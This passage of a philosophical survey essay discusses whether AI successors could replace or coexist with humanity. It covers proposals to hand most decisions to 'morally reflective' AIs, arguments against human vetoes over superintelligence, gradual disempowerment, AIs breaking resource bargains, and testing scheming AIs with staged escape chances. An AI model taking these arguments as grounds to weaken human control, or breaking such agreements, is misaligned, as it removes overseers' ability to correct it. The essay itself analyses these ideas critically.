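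One reply is that moral status has a threshold, and any being that can understand and follow shared moral rules is above it. Speaking of Research's blog post *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) uses this argument to conclude that advanced aliens, if moral, wouldn't experiment on humans. A commenter objected that rationality comes in degrees, so moral agency may too. The author answered that a quantity can come in degrees and still have a limit, as temperature does at absolute zero. That is possible, but it doesn't show that humans have reached the limit. A safer reply is that we have no duty to create beings whose claims would outrank our own. This would help people deciding whether to build a successor, but not people who already live with one.

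### Fading out by choice

The rights objection is much weaker against the voluntary extinction that Derek Shiller proposed in his welfare argument, because nobody would have to die early. If each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would fall below one person in 33 generations, or about a thousand years.

*Why Should We Build Artificial People?* (Balistreri, 2024) describes how parents might bring this about. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu argues that people who want a child have a moral duty to choose the one they expect to have the best life. Balistreri points out that this principle doesn't distinguish between kinds of person. A robotic child would be less vulnerable to disease, and a stored copy of its memory could go into a new body if the old one were destroyed. If its life would also be happier, the principle seems to imply that parents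 should have it instead of a human baby. Humanity could then end through billions of private decisions that parents had every right to make.

Balistreri doubts that many parents would choose this. They tend to want a genetic tie, and a machine that could look after itself from birth might never grow attached to them. But he notes that governments might encourage parents with tax breaks, because artificial people could be more intelligent. A modest subsidy hardly violates anyone's rights, but a policy that made human children unaffordable would raise the problem of consent again. He concludes that if we can't influence machines' values through education, we may have to prevent machines from becoming persons.

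If the choice really is free, little of the objection from rights remains. The people alive have agreed, and humans who are never born have no rights to violate. Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong has to say that the end of humanity is itself a loss. An essay in Salon (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it does so without leaving successors. Someone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible has a strong reason to prevent final extinction, but might not mind terminal extinction if the successors live well.

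### Williams and the aliens

The best-known argument for giving humanity's survival special weight is Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* (2006). Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important. He thinks Renaissance humanists, who believed that humans mattered a great deal in the scheme of things, and Bertrand Russell, who seemed to think that they hardly mattered, both wrongly assumed that there was one. People who favour humans therefore need only mean that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more in some absolute sense.

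Near the end of the essay, Williams imagines aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices or us. He thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?" *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), which defends the essay, draws attention to the version that Williams finds difficult, in which the aliens kill nobody but painlessly rid us of our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as they think necessary. Williams suspects that opponents of the human prejudice might collaborate with the aliens, because they couldn't rule out that their wish to resist was another self-serving prejudice.

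He compares resistance with the way an ethnic or cultural group defends its identity against another group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. He knows that such loyalties often come with lies and violence, but he respects the sense they can give people that their lives have a particular character. He says loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have.

Grau asks whether a universal moralist can justify resistance without relying on loyalty to humans. He complains that Savulescu changes the subject by appealing to self-interest. But the rights discussed above meet Grau's challenge fairly well. They forbid the aliens to kill unwilling people or rewrite their minds, and would forbid us to do the same to the aliens. Williams's case therefore doesn't isolate the value of humanity. A case that does is one in which the aliens only talk to us, everyone who listens chooses freely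 to give up human ways, and within a century nothing recognisably human is left. Somebody who thinks this would be a serious loss, even though nobody did anything wrong, probably has the loyalty that Williams describes.

Peter Singer says he is on the side that does what is right. He would reject the instinct to defend the species if a fair and well-informed judge found that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. That is a demanding condition, and aliens who merely expected to be happier than us wouldn't meet it.

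### The charge of speciesism

"Because he's white" is not a good reason to rescue one person before another, and critics ask why "because she's human" should be any better. Williams replies that the two prejudices work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false. People who rush to save humans from a burning building don't rely on any such further claim. Williams admits that this doesn't prove they aren't prejudiced.

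Singer bases the seriousness of killing on qualities such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams's other reply is to ask why those qualities should count. If they count because we value them, humanity can count for the same reason, since we value it too. If they count because they are simply better, the critic seems to be relying on the cosmic point of view again.

Teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, contain two good objections. The first is that we would probably do less to rescue someone in a permanent vegetative state, so individual qualities already make a difference. The second is that valuing complex culture gives a reason that could apply to any species, unlike valuing humans because they are human. This difference is important for judging successors because they might have complex culture too.

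Savulescu argues that species is arbitrary. If we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't care much. Grau accepts the example but not the conclusion. He thinks the idea of humanity that matters in ethics is the everyday one, which is older than genetics and comes from how people live and respond to one another. The silicon people would count as human in that sense. This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it makes the position much less hostile to artificial successors, because some of them might also be human in that sense.

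A racist can also say that his race matters to him, so the hardest part of the charge remains. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) imagine one person drowning on one side of a pier and two on the other. It seems permissible to save your brother instead of two strangers, but not to save one stranger instead of two because he shares your race. They infer that partiality is justified only if the attachment behind it is itself valuable.

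The best reply to the charge is probably that we have such an attachment to humanity, because we share a long history and a way of life, and that it has limits like any other. A father may spend his evenings reading to his own children, but he may not steal food from other people's children. Similarly, we might reasonably want humanity to continue and give some of our resources to that aim, but that wouldn't entitle us to enslave other minds. This partiality is modest, and nobody else has to share it. An alien could accept that we have good reason to care about humanity without having such a reason itself.

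### Keeping what we already have

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. G. A. Cohen was a Marxist and was not defending privilege. He distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to oneself.

Pugh and colleagues give an example of each kind of reason. If the only way to build a grander pyramid at Giza were to demolish the Great Pyramid, we might refuse even though the new one would be better. A family might also keep a shabby dining table because a much-loved relative made it. Cohen thinks both kinds of reason apply to human beings, who have a certain value and also "are us". He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, and suggests that even envy may be part of what we cherish.

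The bias isn't absolute, and Cohen doesn't say how strong it is. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him telling readers not to expect him to say. The bias's effect depends heavily on the options being compared. Suppose humanity is worth 1, successors with all the resources would be worth 1,000, and keeping humanity going takes 1% of the resources. Let b be the extra weight humanity gets for already existing.

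- Humanity alone: 1 + b
- Successors alone: 1,000
- Both together: 990 + 1 + b

Coexistence beats full replacement if b is more than 9. Refusing successors beats full replacement only if b is more than 999, and it never beats coexistence, because humanity survives either way. So if humanity and its successors can live side by side, Cohen's bias gives a fairly strong reason to keep humanity but almost no reason to keep successors out.

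The bias would also protect a non-human civilisation. If a valuable machine civilisation already existed, a consistent conservative would object to replacing it with a better human one. Pugh and colleagues worry that the attitude may be mere status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already the case. The symmetry between humans and machines makes Cohen's view easier for a cosmopolitan to accept, although it doesn't remove that worry.

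Philosophers disagree about what could justify the bias, and their answers matter for a slow and voluntary extinction. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on our attachment to things that make up part of our lives and that it hurts to lose. If so, the reason to preserve humanity might weaken as people came to care less about it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who judges acts by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value in its own right. Historical significance wouldn't depend on anyone's feelings, and humanity would have plenty of it as the species its successors came from.

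Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, prefers a version of conservatism he calls object-affecting. The rough idea is that destroying a thing is bad for that thing, while failing to create a better one isn't bad for anything. This works well for a pyramid, but its implications are less clear for a species that fades away because its members would rather do something else.

### Being worth continuing

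Frick contrasts two moral reasons to ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. If only the number of happy lives mattered, a more numerous and equally happy successor would be an improvement. But if humanity has final value, extra happy machines wouldn't make up for its loss in the same way, just as extra elephants wouldn't make up for the loss of the last tigers.

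A species doesn't need to be large to survive. Tigers don't need a population of ten million, and a few million humans might be enough to sustain humanity while other minds lived everywhere else. The bigger difficulty is that Frick leaves open what counts as humanity's survival. In the paper *‘Humanity’*, the word seems to name something like a corporate entity, which is more than all the humans alive at a given time. A university is such an entity, and it can outlive everyone who founded it. Whether humanity could outlive all biological humans depends on whether human members are dispensable, as a university's founders are, or essential, as having some students is.

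Samuel Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to survive start from what people alive now care about. One is that much of what we do would lose its point if nobody came after us, which John Danaher used to argue for artificial offspring. Scheffler also thinks we care about humanity's future for its own sake, and that people who value something normally want it to last. For example, a scholar who loves a language would be sorry to learn that nobody will speak it in 500 years, even though she will be dead by then.

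Scheffler's case of worldwide infertility is weaker evidence against a voluntary ending, because the people in it want children and can't have them. A generation that chose to be among the last might not despair, at least if its successors carried on its projects, as Danaher requires. Scheffler seems to care less about who comes next than about whether what we value continues.

### A humanism that allows people to change

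Samuel's essay in Vox replies directly to successionists. Dan Faggella had told the symposium that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only its current carrier. If AI could carry it further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Samuel answers that nobody assigns value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves.

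This is close to Williams's argument, and a good answer to anyone who thinks that the universe wants intelligence to grow. But it doesn't show that we should put ourselves first. If AIs were conscious, they would be "someone" too, and things would be valuable to them. Nate Soares, who also denies that any value system is built into the universe, still cares about all sentient beings. So people who agree about where value comes from can still disagree about how much strangers matter.

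Samuel doesn't want to stop humans from changing. She criticises the common response that fixed traits make humans unique and that technology should only cure diseases, citing Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human". She argues that humans have never been static. Farming changed our diet and reshaped our jaws, she says, and algorithms are now reshaping our attention. She asks for a new humanism that sets out what we want our species to become and which technological changes to embrace or refuse. That seems the right demand, but it brings back the problem of telling an improvement from a mere change. If value is always value to someone, she also has to decide whether the people before or after the change should judge it.

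### Beside us or descended from us

None of these thinkers gives a verdict on every kind of successor, but their arguments suggest the following.

| Thinker | Successors alongside humans | Successors descended from humans, with no ordinary humans left |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Acceptable if they leave human life alone | Acceptable if we could still recognise them as "us" |
| Cohen | Acceptable, and worth keeping once they exist | A loss, though a large enough gain might outweigh it |
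| Scheffler | Acceptable | Acceptable if they carry on much of what we value |
| Frick | Acceptable if humanity continues | Depends on whether they count as humanity |
| Samuel | Probably acceptable if people still matter | Acceptable if humans chose the changes for good reasons |

The first column is easy because loyalty to a group doesn't require hostility to its neighbours. In an earlier book, Williams considered whether humans and aliens might form a confederation or merely sign a non-aggression pact. Either would let a very strange civilisation flourish without our having to become like it.

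Descent is a harder case because it can be gradual. Most people would say that a cathedral had survived if masons replaced every stone over eight centuries, but not if they knocked it down and built a better one in a week. Pugh and colleagues think that partiality for humanity can at most set limits on enhancement, and that some enhancements, such as longer lives, could help to preserve what we value about ourselves. So a person with a strong attachment to humanity could accept descendants who think faster, live in computers and don't understand our humour, if each generation had good reason to see the next as its own.

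The AI researcher at the symposium hoped that training on human text would be enough to keep the human spirit alive. Most of these thinkers would disagree, because a machine can learn from human writing without belonging to the human community. Scheffler would also ask whether the machine went on caring about anything in that writing.

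## Proposals to hand over gradually or to divide resources

If humans and other minds are to live side by side, someone has to decide who makes the major decisions and how to divide the stars between them. One proposal is a handoff, in which humans deliberately transfer most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends this proposal in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation.

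He claims that people should eventually let AIs make most of the important decisions, and that these AIs should be reflective, meaning that they think hard about ethics and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He says someone could accept either claim without the other. He is very worried about AIs that would lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans.

He supports the first claim by arguing that AIs could become more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and fast enough to handle a crisis that unfolds quicker than any human can think. He doubts that human rulers with AI advisers would do as well, because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. He compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison is fair when the human and the machine share a goal, as they do in chess, but a veto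 also protects people whose aims differ from the expert's. This is one reason why patients may refuse treatment from doctors who know far more medicine.

### Six conditions and three worlds

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most decisions only to AIs that meet six conditions.

1. There is strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, either from their good behaviour when they had a chance to misbehave or from study of their inner workings.
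2. They are good at philosophy, want to find the moral truth, and will hold unpopular views when the arguments support them.
3. They don't want to lock in their current values.
4. Their desires are coherent and change only for good reasons, which he says isn't yet true of AI.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they receive, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they receive most of them.
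6. They have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and have spent a period advising humans on high-stakes decisions.

One reader asked why an aligned AI would endorse a morality that differed from ours. The answer depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that pursues what its makers would ideally want might follow a surprising moral argument that they would have accepted after enough thought. An AI aligned only in Christiano's narrower sense would presumably stop when its operators told it to, so they would not really have handed over control.

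Bentham's Bulldog thinks the stakes are enormous because he believes three kinds of future differ greatly in value. In an optimal world, somebody optimises the future according to the right values. In a compromise world, somebody optimises it according to a deal among reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, nobody optimises it according to any particular values, much as today. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He expects a well-executed handoff to produce the optimal world if moral realism is true and the compromise world if it isn't. Without a handoff, he expects the unguided world.

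He illustrates the first gap with population ethics. Totalists rank populations by total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the same resources could support 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1 each or a single life with a welfare of 10. A totalist scores these futures at 1,000 and 10, so the second is worth 1% of the first. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 2 scores them at −1,000 and 8. Each would therefore regard the other's preferred future as a disaster or close to it.

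This shows that choosing the wrong theory could lose a great deal of value, but a compromise need not choose one. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an AI that acts as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to the views that humans would reach on reflection. In his example, totalists hold half the seats. If the parliament simply divided the galaxies, the totalists would get half of them. They would then have at least half of the value they could have had, much more than 10%, unless they thought the other galaxies were used in ways worse than leaving them empty. His ratio is more plausible if the correct view holds very few seats, or if, on that view, what the other parties do with their share is bad.

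The second gap comes from his pessimism about people. He points out that most decisions ignore wild animals, who make up almost all sentient beings, mainly because few people have thought about them. He fears that humans would similarly neglect digital minds. An essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series gives similar figures for the whole future, with a better than 80% chance of surviving this century but a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. On those numbers, making survival certain would multiply the expected value of the future by at most 1.25, while making the future as good as possible would multiply it by more than ten.

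Such ratios can also justify alarming gambles. Suppose the AIs have a probability p of being as good as they seem, and a mistake would leave nothing of value. If an optimal world is worth 1 and an unguided one 0.01, handing over has the higher expected value whenever p is above 1%. If the best result is a compromise worth 0.1, p has to be above 10%. So if the choice were now or never, someone who trusted the ratios should hand over the world even to AIs that would probably ruin it.

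Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend this. He says people shouldn't hand over until they are sure they have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". But by his own ratios, the alternative is worse in expectation even when success is unlikely, so the exception could permit the handovers his rule forbids. People can usually wait, as with Shiller's replacement of humanity. Bentham's Bulldog expects that within 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead, and 500 years is a short delay when the future at stake spans galaxies.

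He would also like humans to be able to reverse an early handoff through a legal process, such as a constitutional convention. But no court could enforce that process against a superintelligence. It would work only if the AIs chose to honour it, so it offers little protection if they are misaligned.

### Losing control without choosing to

Humans might also lose power without deciding to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a series of small improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover or any coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main cause, as machines become a better alternative to humans.

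People now influence these systems partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. But Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions also tend to serve people because they depend on them. For example, a government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them fairly content. If machines did the work and fought the wars, this reason would weaken, even if every citizen could still vote.

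Each step of a gradual handover might look sensible when people took it. Suppose that every year they delegate to AI a tenth of the decisions they still make. After 22 years they would make less than a tenth of the original number, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. They would have reached that point without voting on whether humans should remain in charge.

A chosen handoff differs in two main ways from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Somebody checks whether the AIs are fit to govern and can refuse to hand over power if they aren't, and the AIs that take over want to do what is right. In gradual disempowerment, AIs gain influence because they are competitive, which is no evidence that they are good. Bentham's Bulldog contrasts his scrupulous AIs with the "myopic profit-maximizers" that he associates with gradual disempowerment.

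But he admits that one good kind of handoff might look much the same from outside. AIs would make more and more of the decisions and eventually receive political rights, just as each generation takes over from the last without a formal transfer of power. He expects some moments of choice to remain, because someone would still have to give AIs control of the legal system. By then, however, the economy might depend on them so heavily that refusing would be ruinous, and the right to refuse would no longer protect people.

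This makes some of his practical advice risky. He says his arguments give some reason to be wary of efforts that make it harder for AI to make government decisions, though he has no such objection to limits on profit-maximising AIs in private firms. Keeping humans in government may be one of the few ways to preserve a real choice until somebody has checked his six conditions. He also suggests that companies and governments build good character into AIs well in advance, which would help whether or not anyone made a formal decision.

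### One mind, one vote

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that a handoff would disenfranchise humans by arguing that refusing one could disenfranchise digital minds. He expects almost all future sentient beings to be digital, and cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one. If they deserved political rights, a government of humans alone would exclude nearly everyone. Giving them the vote would fit liberal principles and would eventually amount to a handoff.

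A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that states and powerful companies can rewrite an AI's entire mind, and would quickly create digital minds that voted in their interests. A company that ran ten billion copies of a loyal model could outvote all of the world's roughly eight billion humans. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by a company wouldn't be virtuous, and that he supports handing over only to virtuous AIs. The reader replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous to win them the vote, then use its access to their minds to take control.

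The essay proposes two safeguards against power grabs: an international project to build the governing AIs, and a rule that leading models from rival companies must agree on any plan. Both would make capture harder, but the danger would remain as long as somebody could alter the models afterwards, however good their original values were. If the chance of a successful capture were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years would be about 63%. Human governments face the same cumulative risk, but the capture of one leaves the others in place.

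### Earth for us, the galaxies for the good

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a bargain for the case where AIs are trustworthy but their discoveries about morality don't appeal to most people. Present human values would govern the solar system and perhaps the surrounding region, while reflective AIs would use distant resources for whatever is best. He thinks common-sense morality is mostly about what happens around Earth, whereas nearly all of the universe's resources are far away and would take a very long time to reach.

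Invented numbers show why both sides might accept. Suppose the nearby region contains 1% of all resources. The human side gives 90 points to a nearby region run by its own values and 10 points to a distant region run the same way, or 8 if AIs filled the distant region with happy people instead. The impartial side, which cares only about the total good, gets one point for each 1% of resources that go to whatever is best.

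| Outcome | Human side | Impartial side |
|---|---|---|
| Human values govern everything | 100 | 0 |
| Reflective AIs govern everything | 8 | 100 |
| The bargain | 98 | 99 |
| An even chance of either side governing everything | 54 | 50 |

Both sides do far better from the bargain than from an even contest, because they mostly want different things. The human side should refuse it only if its chance of winning everything is above about 98%, and the impartial side only if its own chance is above 99%.

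The bargain breaks down if one side hates what the other would do with its share. Some theories of population ethics imply the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that most people might be horrified if the AIs filled space with such a population. If the human side scored that outcome at −100 instead of 8, the bargain would be worth −10 to it and the even contest 0, so it should refuse the bargain. The two sides could agree to ban such uses of space, but the ban might deprive the impartial side of most of what it wanted.

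Dividing resources also works less well when both sides want the same ones. If two parties each value every galaxy equally and care nothing for the other's share, an even division gives each only half of what it wants, which is what it would expect from an even contest. They would still have reason to avoid a wasteful war. Humans and AIs might be in this position if human appetites kept growing, and Adelstein's interview with Forethought discusses whether people's selfish desires would ever level off.

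Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Once the AIs held 99% of resources, they could take the rest, and the impartial side would gain one point while the human side lost 90. If k is the chance that the AIs keep their word, the bargain is worth 8 + 90k to the human side, which is better than the even contest only if k is above 51%. An AI that cared only about the total good would have a reason to break the deal as soon as it safely could. So the human side needs either enough power to defend its region or AIs that respect an agreement for its own sake.

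### Good neighbours with strange hobbies

Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues for respecting agents whose values differ from ours. Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that would turn our atoms into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also want to repurpose our atoms, for whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. He thinks we should differ from both by having a kind of niceness that gives other agents' preferences some weight in themselves. In his view, this means we must not kill or enslave agents who want different things, and should help them on their own terms when doing so takes few resources.

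He separates two fears about misaligned AI that people usually treat as one. The first is that it will kill everybody, steal and overthrow governments, and the second is that its values will shape the future in place of ours. To consider the second fear alone, he imagines a group of people who like paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, but spend their spare money on making paperclips and fill their garages with them. Liberals normally think this is the group's own business, like collecting stamps or watching trashy television.

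The paperclip-lovers then work harder and cooperate better than everyone else, and gain most of the world's power without cheating or hurting anybody. Other people keep their rights and have plenty of room for their own projects, but most of the future's resources go into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he says it would be a very different kind of problem from an invasion, more like losing a race to settle empty land. Distant galaxies aren't "ours" in any meaningful sense, and we would be the aggressors if we attacked the paperclip-lovers to get them.

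Someone who welcomes strange successors can compete with peaceful AIs for influence over the future, and try hard not to build any whose aims would waste it, without claiming a right to destroy those that already exist. Her tolerance need not extend to keeping slaves or torturing digital minds, which nobody may do even in their own territory. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would draw on the values of all humans, partly for the sake of fairness. Carlsmith would also include the values of AIs that are moral patients and already share the world with us. He argues that excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesism, and that excluding them because their values differ from ours would justify excluding many humans too.

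Respect for boundaries is also practical, because it lets agents with different values avoid fighting, at least when they have comparable power. Carlsmith thinks humans and AIs may well pass through a stage like this, and that a fair offer made then could give AIs a reason to cooperate. The bargain over the galaxies would be easiest to strike at that stage, before either side was confident of winning. But he doesn't think respecting boundaries is enough. Agents could respect each other's property in a world without love, joy or consciousness, so somebody who cares about these things needs enough power to sustain them.

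None of this determines how much each side should get. Soares thinks fairness matters but doesn't oblige us to even out our share with the ant-people's. That fits with Carlsmith's respect for boundaries, at least if both sides acquired their regions honestly. By the same reasoning, humans with the poorer region couldn't demand an equal share either.

Equal shares would have odd effects. If every civilisation got the same amount, one could double its share by splitting in two. If every individual got the same amount, digital minds could increase theirs by copying themselves. Dividing resources according to who already holds them avoids both problems but rewards whoever grabs them first, which would encourage a race into space. An agreement made before anyone sets out would probably be fairer than any of these rules, although the parties would have to include or represent minds that don't exist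 yet.

### Wronging the minds we align

Handing over safely requires aligned AI. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that aligning an AI could seriously wrong it. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds in about 2080. The company gives her fake chances to escape and to exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also makes her feel fear when she has unwelcome thoughts, deletes many of her copies, and sells her labour.

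Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma plausibly suffers: wrongful creation, destruction, infliction of suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. The company would have to avoid or justify all ten and show that it wasn't harming her in some way that humans can't imagine.

Fixing one problem often makes another worse. The company could save backups instead of deleting copies, but it would then have to decide what to do with a growing number of stored people. It could ask for her consent, but having to deceive her makes informed consent hard to get. It could give her enough pleasure to outweigh the suffering, but that wouldn't cancel the wrong, just as supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. The pleasure would also do nothing for the copies already deleted.

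Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't design an AI to be happy to serve from the start, because nobody knows how to write such values in. The company has to produce them through the same long process of testing and correction. An AI made to want servitude may also lack self-respect, or the chance to reconsider what it wants.

Emma resembles a human closely enough that her treatment looks plainly wrong. The argument is less certain for successors of present language models, which may not be moral patients. Bradley and Saad think it still gives reason for concern if there is even a 1% chance that an AI has interests like ours. In the story, Emma's copies go through about ten billion subjective years of tests before the final release. At 1%, that is equivalent in expectation to 100 million years of testing on beings who certainly have such interests. Someone who thinks the chance is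 far below 1% can reasonably worry less, but would need evidence for that confidence.

People who favour a handoff face a conflict between testing AIs for safety and treating them well. The best evidence that an AI isn't scheming would come from giving it what looks like a real chance to betray us, which usually means deceiving it. Emma's makers also train her to avoid reflecting on her own values, as an extra safety measure. An AI with that aversion would fail the second and third of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions, but an AI without it might reflect on its values and stop being aligned. Giving AIs rights before the tests would be dangerous, but if we wait until afterwards, the AIs with the strongest claim to rights will already have been wronged.

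One lesser-evil defence is that mistreating some AIs is justified if it prevents a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad don't rule this out, but they note that people have often used such reasoning to harm outsiders for their own group's benefit. A company also can't easily plead self-defence against a danger it created.

They tentatively suggest a global moratorium on more advanced systems until there is an adequate plan for alignment and ethical treatment, though they admit this may be unrealistic. Their milder proposals include more research, legal protections, bans on designs that show the main signs of consciousness, and a tax that rises both with the strength of those signs and with how badly the AI's treatment would wrong it if it were a moral patient. Such bans would also weaken the claim that human government must disenfranchise a vast digital majority, because people can wait to create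 that majority until they know how to treat it well.

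## What separates moral progress from mere change in values

Bentham's Bulldog would hand power only to AIs that change their desires for good reasons, and Sigal Samuel wants people to decide which changes in themselves to embrace. Both need a standard for judging changes in values. It must go beyond what people prefer now, so that some changes can count as improvements, and it must also rule some changes out. The two main candidates are moral truth, if it exists, and what people would endorse on reflection.

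### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the best-known version of endorsement on reflection in the AI debate. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

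In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder, even though Fred has decided on it.

CEV extends this to everyone. It is what humanity would want if people

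- knew more,
- thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better,
- were more the people they wished they were, and
- had grown up further together, so that they reached their views by living and arguing with others instead of thinking alone.

A superintelligence would work out what these improved people would want and act only where their wishes cohere. A strong and settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. If humanity wanted nothing coherent, the system should shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step that people could use to choose a better arrangement.

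He was also inclined to make it easier for our distant future selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was probably a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not a good reason to fill everybody's life with them.

### Abolition and the implant

Yudkowsky mentions slavery as an institution that once seemed normal and harmless. We can apply his four changes to a slaveholder in 1800. If he knew more, he would understand that the people he owned were as intelligent as he was and suffered as he would. If he thought better, he would notice that he could never accept his own children being treated the same way. If he were more the person he wished he were, he would probably be less greedy. And if he had grown up further together with the rest of humanity,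 he would have had to listen to the people he enslaved, whose objections were strong and clear.

Some slaveholders might still refuse to give up slavery, since some presumably knew it was wrong but wanted the money. But CEV depends on everyone's wishes, including those of the enslaved, and these seem very likely to cohere against slavery.

Suppose a company sells a brain implant that removes the distress people feel when they see others suffer. Its customers are happier and recommend it to their friends, and after fifty years everyone has one. Most hospitals have closed because few people want to work in them. Everybody says the implant was a great improvement, but most of the first customers would have refused it if they had known what would follow. They wanted relief from a painful feeling and still wanted somebody to look after the sick.

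People approve of both abolition and the implant afterwards, so we can't tell from their approval which change was progress. People before abolition would have endorsed it if they had known more and thought better, while people before the implant would have rejected it. Yudkowsky says that extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", but the implant bypasses that process by altering the people who judge it.

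The result of this test depends heavily on the values it starts from. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake if it led there. He is sure that something about a good future would horrify us too. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the project, but a judge from 1800 might well have rejected the America of 2000.

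A longer extrapolation would probably have removed this prejudice. But the further one extrapolates, the stranger the imagined people become, and the harder it is to tell whether they have learned something or their values have merely changed. Yudkowsky would trust a volition he couldn't comprehend only if he had a comprehensible reason to.

### The same arguments in a different order

Reflection may also have more than one possible result. Suppose views about how much animals matter lie on a scale from 0 to 10, and an argument persuades a woman only if its conclusion is within 2 points of what she already thinks. She starts at 4. If she first hears an argument for 6, she moves to 6 and then rejects an argument for 3 as too far-fetched. If she hears the argument for 3 first, she moves to 3 and rejects the argument for 6. In both cases she hears the same arguments and is satisfied with her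 conclusion.

A superintelligence could try every order. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. But if half end at 6 and half at 3, somebody still has to decide whether to take the average, pick one or keep both open.

The same problem arises between people. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but if they walk a hundred miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart. Humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after much more.

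How far apart two people's views end up after long reflection depends on whether anything draws them together. If each view moves one point up or down at random with every step of reflection, the typical gap between them is about 14 points after 100 steps and about 141 after 10,000. But if each step also begins by drawing both views a tenth of the way towards a common point, the gap settles at about 3 points, however many steps they take. Human nature or moral truth might provide such a common point.

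Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect convergence. Many moral disagreements come from factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which CEV would correct. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side in a conflict hates the other, while the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up.

Forethought accepts that better reasoning would remove many disagreements, but doubts that it would remove enough. People now agree about the value of health partly because it helps with almost any aim. With advanced technology, someone who valued only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which would offer little to someone who valued satisfying preferences, because few preferences would be left to satisfy. Some present agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced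 a divine revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

### Choosing how to reflect

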